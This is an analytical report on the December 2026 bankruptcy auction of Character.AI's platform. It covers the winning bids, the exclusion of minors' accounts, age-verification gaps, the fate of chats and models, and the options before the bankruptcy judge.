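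A court could meet both needs by separating the copy kept as evidence from the buyer's copy. An independent custodian could hold the relevant chats, training records and models under seal, release them only to people with a court's permission, and destroy them when the cases end. Toysmart's lawyers did something similar when they kept its customer list until the creditors' claims were satisfied. Character.AI's archive is far larger and more dangerous to store, and the estate would have to set aside money for a custodian before paying its creditors.

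## December 2026: the auction result and the decision before the court

Character Technologies held its auction on 1 December, while the states were still objecting to the sale. The next day it announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. It added that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts. This meets only part of the states' objection, because the company doesn't know how old all its users are and the sale still includes the models. Judge Shannon will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

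### How the price rose

Smirks and Pangs' winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings finished second with $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration, Faisal reports. As backup bidder, it can buy the platform if the winning deal falls through. Disney won its separate licence for the $20 million it had offered in October.

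Press accounts give only the opening and final bids, but these suggest how the bidding went. Smirks and Pangs would have paid $10 million if nobody else had bid. If a rival won, the estate would owe Smirks and Pangs a $350,000 break-up fee, so a rival's bid would benefit creditors only if it exceeded $10.35 million. Once Immersive was willing to pay $22.5 million, Smirks and Pangs had to offer more or lose.

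The company has not itemised the non-cash part of the winning bid, which is worth at least $7 million. It probably includes debts that the buyer will take over, as the opening offer did. Smirks and Pangs is also taking over 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. In bankruptcy, a buyer can normally take over a contract only after its overdue bills are paid. Those payments help the suppliers, but other creditors can share only the cash.

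Character.AI had struggled to find a buyer before it filed for bankruptcy. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker blamed the lawsuits and investigations. Smirks and Pangs requires a sale order that would shield it from claims over past chats, so part of the price pays for legal protection.

The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, compared with $30 million in the opening offers. The extra $14.7 million equals about seven weeks of the company's losses at the August rate.

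### The company's answer to its critics

Some reports had described Smirks and Pangs as a buyer of data. Harrison Dupré, for example, wrote that it was seeking to acquire "Character.AI's data for $10 million". *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* rejected that description. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the service running, and that users' information had to move with the platform so that users could still open their accounts, characters and old chats.

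Smirks and Pangs is paying for an app, a brand and dozens of server contracts, which it would hardly need if it planned to keep the chats and close the service. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that it wants only the data. Continuing the business also helps the company legally, because it fits the judge's reasoning in the 23andMe case and California's exception for transfers in a bankruptcy.

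The new owner could keep the chatbot service running while training models on old conversations or using them to target advertisements, and users would see no change in the app. In the contract it signed in November, Smirks and Pangs accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. The December announcement describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI, but mentions no term that would let anyone enforce that commitment. The states accuse Character.AI of weak age checks and misleading safety claims, so they would probably not consider its existing standards high enough even if the buyer maintained them.

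The states want the buyer to be bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments and to face limits on reselling sensitive chats, according to The News International. Those terms should be only a small burden on Smirks and Pangs if it intends to do what it has announced.

### Whose chats stay out of the sale

The company has promised that "No accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" will go to Smirks and Pangs. The promise has no geographic limit, so it should cover minors abroad as well as the 2.1 million US accounts the states have counted. The company should also be able to keep it, because each chat is linked to the user's profile, as the states pointed out in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

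The promise has different results for different children:

| User | Would the buyer get the chats? |
|---|---|
| Aged 16, gave her real birth date | No |
| Aged 15, registered as a 20-year-old | Yes, unless an age check identified him |
| Aged 19, joined at 16 with her real birth date | Probably, including chats from before she turned 18 |
| Aged 12, used his mother's account | Yes |

The 19-year-old's position depends on what "under-18 users" means. The phrase most naturally means people who are under 18 now, which would not include her. The states had asked the judge to exclude everything users wrote as minors, so the company would have conceded less than they wanted.

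The number of accounts that go to the buyer also depends on the date used to measure users' ages. If the 2.1 million accounts belong to people who are now 13 to 17, in equal numbers at each age, about 420,000 of them turn 18 each year, or 1,150 a day. Measuring age at closing on 31 December instead of at the start of the hearing on 7 December would therefore transfer about 28,000 more accounts. The true number is probably higher, since more of the users are likely to be 17 than 13. A rule based on the user's age when each message was sent would avoid the problem, and the company could apply it automatically wherever it has the right birth date.

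### Minors who gave a false age

A 15-year-old who registered as an adult is much harder to find. The company has used age-assurance technology in the United States since late 2025, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the exclusion relies on that technology's results or only on the birth dates users typed. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €158,000 in 2026, partly for insufficient age verification, according to the OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026). The fine may concern older checks, but it gives the court another reason to ask how the company identified minors.

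The company could exclude every account that an age check flags as likely to be a child's, but some adults would lose their accounts by mistake. Suppose that 975,000 of the roughly 19.5 million US accounts registered to adults, or 5%, belong to minors, and that the check catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the accounts that do belong to adults. It would find 780,000 minors' accounts, miss 195,000, and wrongly flag about 926,000 adults' accounts.

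These rates are only illustrative, but more than half the flagged accounts could easily belong to adults. That would be a serious problem if the company deleted them at once, but less of one if it held them back and let people prove their age. Adults who still used the service could get their accounts back within days. Those who had left years ago might never notice the request, but they would lose only accounts they had abandoned.

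### Characters and models

The phrase "associated data" is also unclear. Until December 2024, minors could create public characters, and some adults may have chatted for years with a character that a 15-year-old wrote. If the character counts as the teenager's data, those adults could lose it. If it doesn't, the buyer gets a description and sample dialogue that a child wrote, which may include details of the child's life.

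The exclusion does not seem to cover the models, although the states had asked the judge to exclude those trained on minors' chats. The company lists "AI models" among the assets Smirks and Pangs will receive, and its promise about minors mentions only accounts and data.

### What happens to the excluded accounts

Excluding an account from the sale does not delete it. Its chats would remain with Character Technologies, which will have sold its app and nearly all its business. The announcement doesn't mention how long the company would keep the chats, who would protect them or whether the company would destroy them.

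The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, is also taking over the server contracts, so it will physically hold any excluded chats that are still on those servers at closing, even though it hasn't bought them. To prevent this, Character.AI would have to delete the chats before then or move them and pay for secure storage. It can't delete them all while families and states need some as evidence.

The company could also try to sell the excluded chats later under a reorganisation plan. The Code would not require an ombudsman for that sale, which is the gap Bradley identified. The states would surely object, but a deletion deadline in the sale order would avoid a second dispute.

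Minors who followed the rules would also lose something. The 16-year-old can no longer have open-ended chats on Character.AI, but she may still use Stories and have characters she wants to keep. The company promised existing users access "without interruption", but it can't keep that promise to her if her account isn't transferred. She could open a new account with the new owner under a false birth date, but then she would again be one of the children the exclusion fails to protect. Letting her download her characters before the sale closes might make that less tempting.

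### The ombudsman's advice

Press coverage up to 6 December does not mention a report by Lucy Thomson, the ombudsman. She may have filed one that the press did not cover, and the Code also lets her speak at the hearing. North Carolina's attorney general had said reports would come before any sale.

The company announced the final terms on a Wednesday and the hearing begins the following Monday, so she has only two full working days to study them. She might help most by answering factual questions that the announcement leaves open, such as how the company decided which users were under 18 and whether it can tell which models were trained on their chats.

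### Approving the sale on the current terms

Shannon could approve the sale as the company has presented it. Adult users would keep their accounts and chats, creditors would get the cash by the end of the year, and Smirks and Pangs would have its protection from past claims. The price is unlikely to be an obstacle, since two bidders competed and creditors would receive more than twice the cash in the opening offer.

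The judge would first have to either accept the company's argument that its privacy policy permits the transfer, or apply the Bankruptcy Code's stricter test and find that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful. The attorneys general will probably try to show that it is unlawful. If they lost, adult users would have to rely on general privacy law and the buyer's good intentions.

Opponents would then need to move quickly, because an appeal would probably come too late after the sale closes. Under the federal bankruptcy rules, a sale order normally takes effect after 14 days, but the judge can waive the wait. An order on 8 December could take effect by 22 December, nine days before the planned closing.

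### Approving it with conditions

A sale order could require Smirks and Pangs to follow the existing privacy policy, honour deletion requests and impose the same duties on any later owner. It could also ban selling the chats separately from the platform. 23andMe's buyer accepted some similar terms. A court could enforce these promises to users, and creditors would still receive the full price if the buyer agreed to these terms.

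Smirks and Pangs could refuse the conditions, because its contract rules out duties it has not accepted. But the threat of refusal is weaker than it was in November. Immersive's cash offer is only $2.2 million lower, so if Immersive accepted the conditions, replacing Smirks and Pangs would cost creditors about 9% of the cash. Smirks and Pangs would also lose the platform to a competitor.

Immersive has drawbacks as a substitute. The public knows little about its plans for users' data, and Thomson would need time to examine them. If losses continue at the August rate, a week's delay would cost the estate about $2 million, nearly as much as the difference between the bids.

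Shannon has already shown that he is willing to set terms. He approved Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse bidder only if it named its backer, according to Harrison Dupré. Approval with conditions seems the most likely outcome, because the company has already conceded that some data should be left out of the sale.

### Leaving out more of the data

Smalley notes that the court can restrict or block the sale of user data. Shannon could therefore approve the platform's sale but exclude more data than the company has offered to exclude, such as everything users wrote before they turned 18.

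Inactive accounts are another good candidate for exclusion from the sale. The company says it needs to transfer data so that existing users can continue their chats. That justifies moving active accounts, but not those of people who left in 2023. At least 9 million US accounts may be inactive. Leaving them out would protect the people least likely to hear about the sale, without interrupting the service for current users.

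The buyer would lose the chance to win those people back, along with a large amount of possible training data. It might ask for a lower price. If it did, creditors could at least learn how much of the bid had been for old conversations.

### Asking users for consent

Shannon could require users' agreement before a buyer receives their chats. This would be easier for a buyer that runs the app than for one that wants only an archive, because the app's operator can ask users when they log in. An independent custodian could hold the remaining chats for a fixed period, then delete those whose owners had not returned.

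The question would have to be specific. A user may want the new owner to store her chats so that a character remembers her, but not to train models on them. If the app offers a single button for both, many people will agree to training just to keep their characters.

A consent requirement would conflict with the contract, so Smirks and Pangs could withdraw. It would also be hard to ask millions of users for consent before 31 December. By imposing the requirement, Shannon would go further than the judge in the 23andMe case did.

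### Refusing the sale

If Shannon refused to approve the platform's sale to any bidder, he could still approve Disney's licence, which includes no user data. Creditors would lose the $24.7 million, more than half the cash in the two winning bids. The company could look for another buyer, but a refusal on privacy grounds would deter the same kind of bidder the lawsuits had already discouraged.

The app would then probably close, a risk that Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) had reported in October. Users would lose their characters. A refusal would protect their privacy only if Shannon also required the company to delete the chats or, before paying creditors, to set aside money to store them safely.
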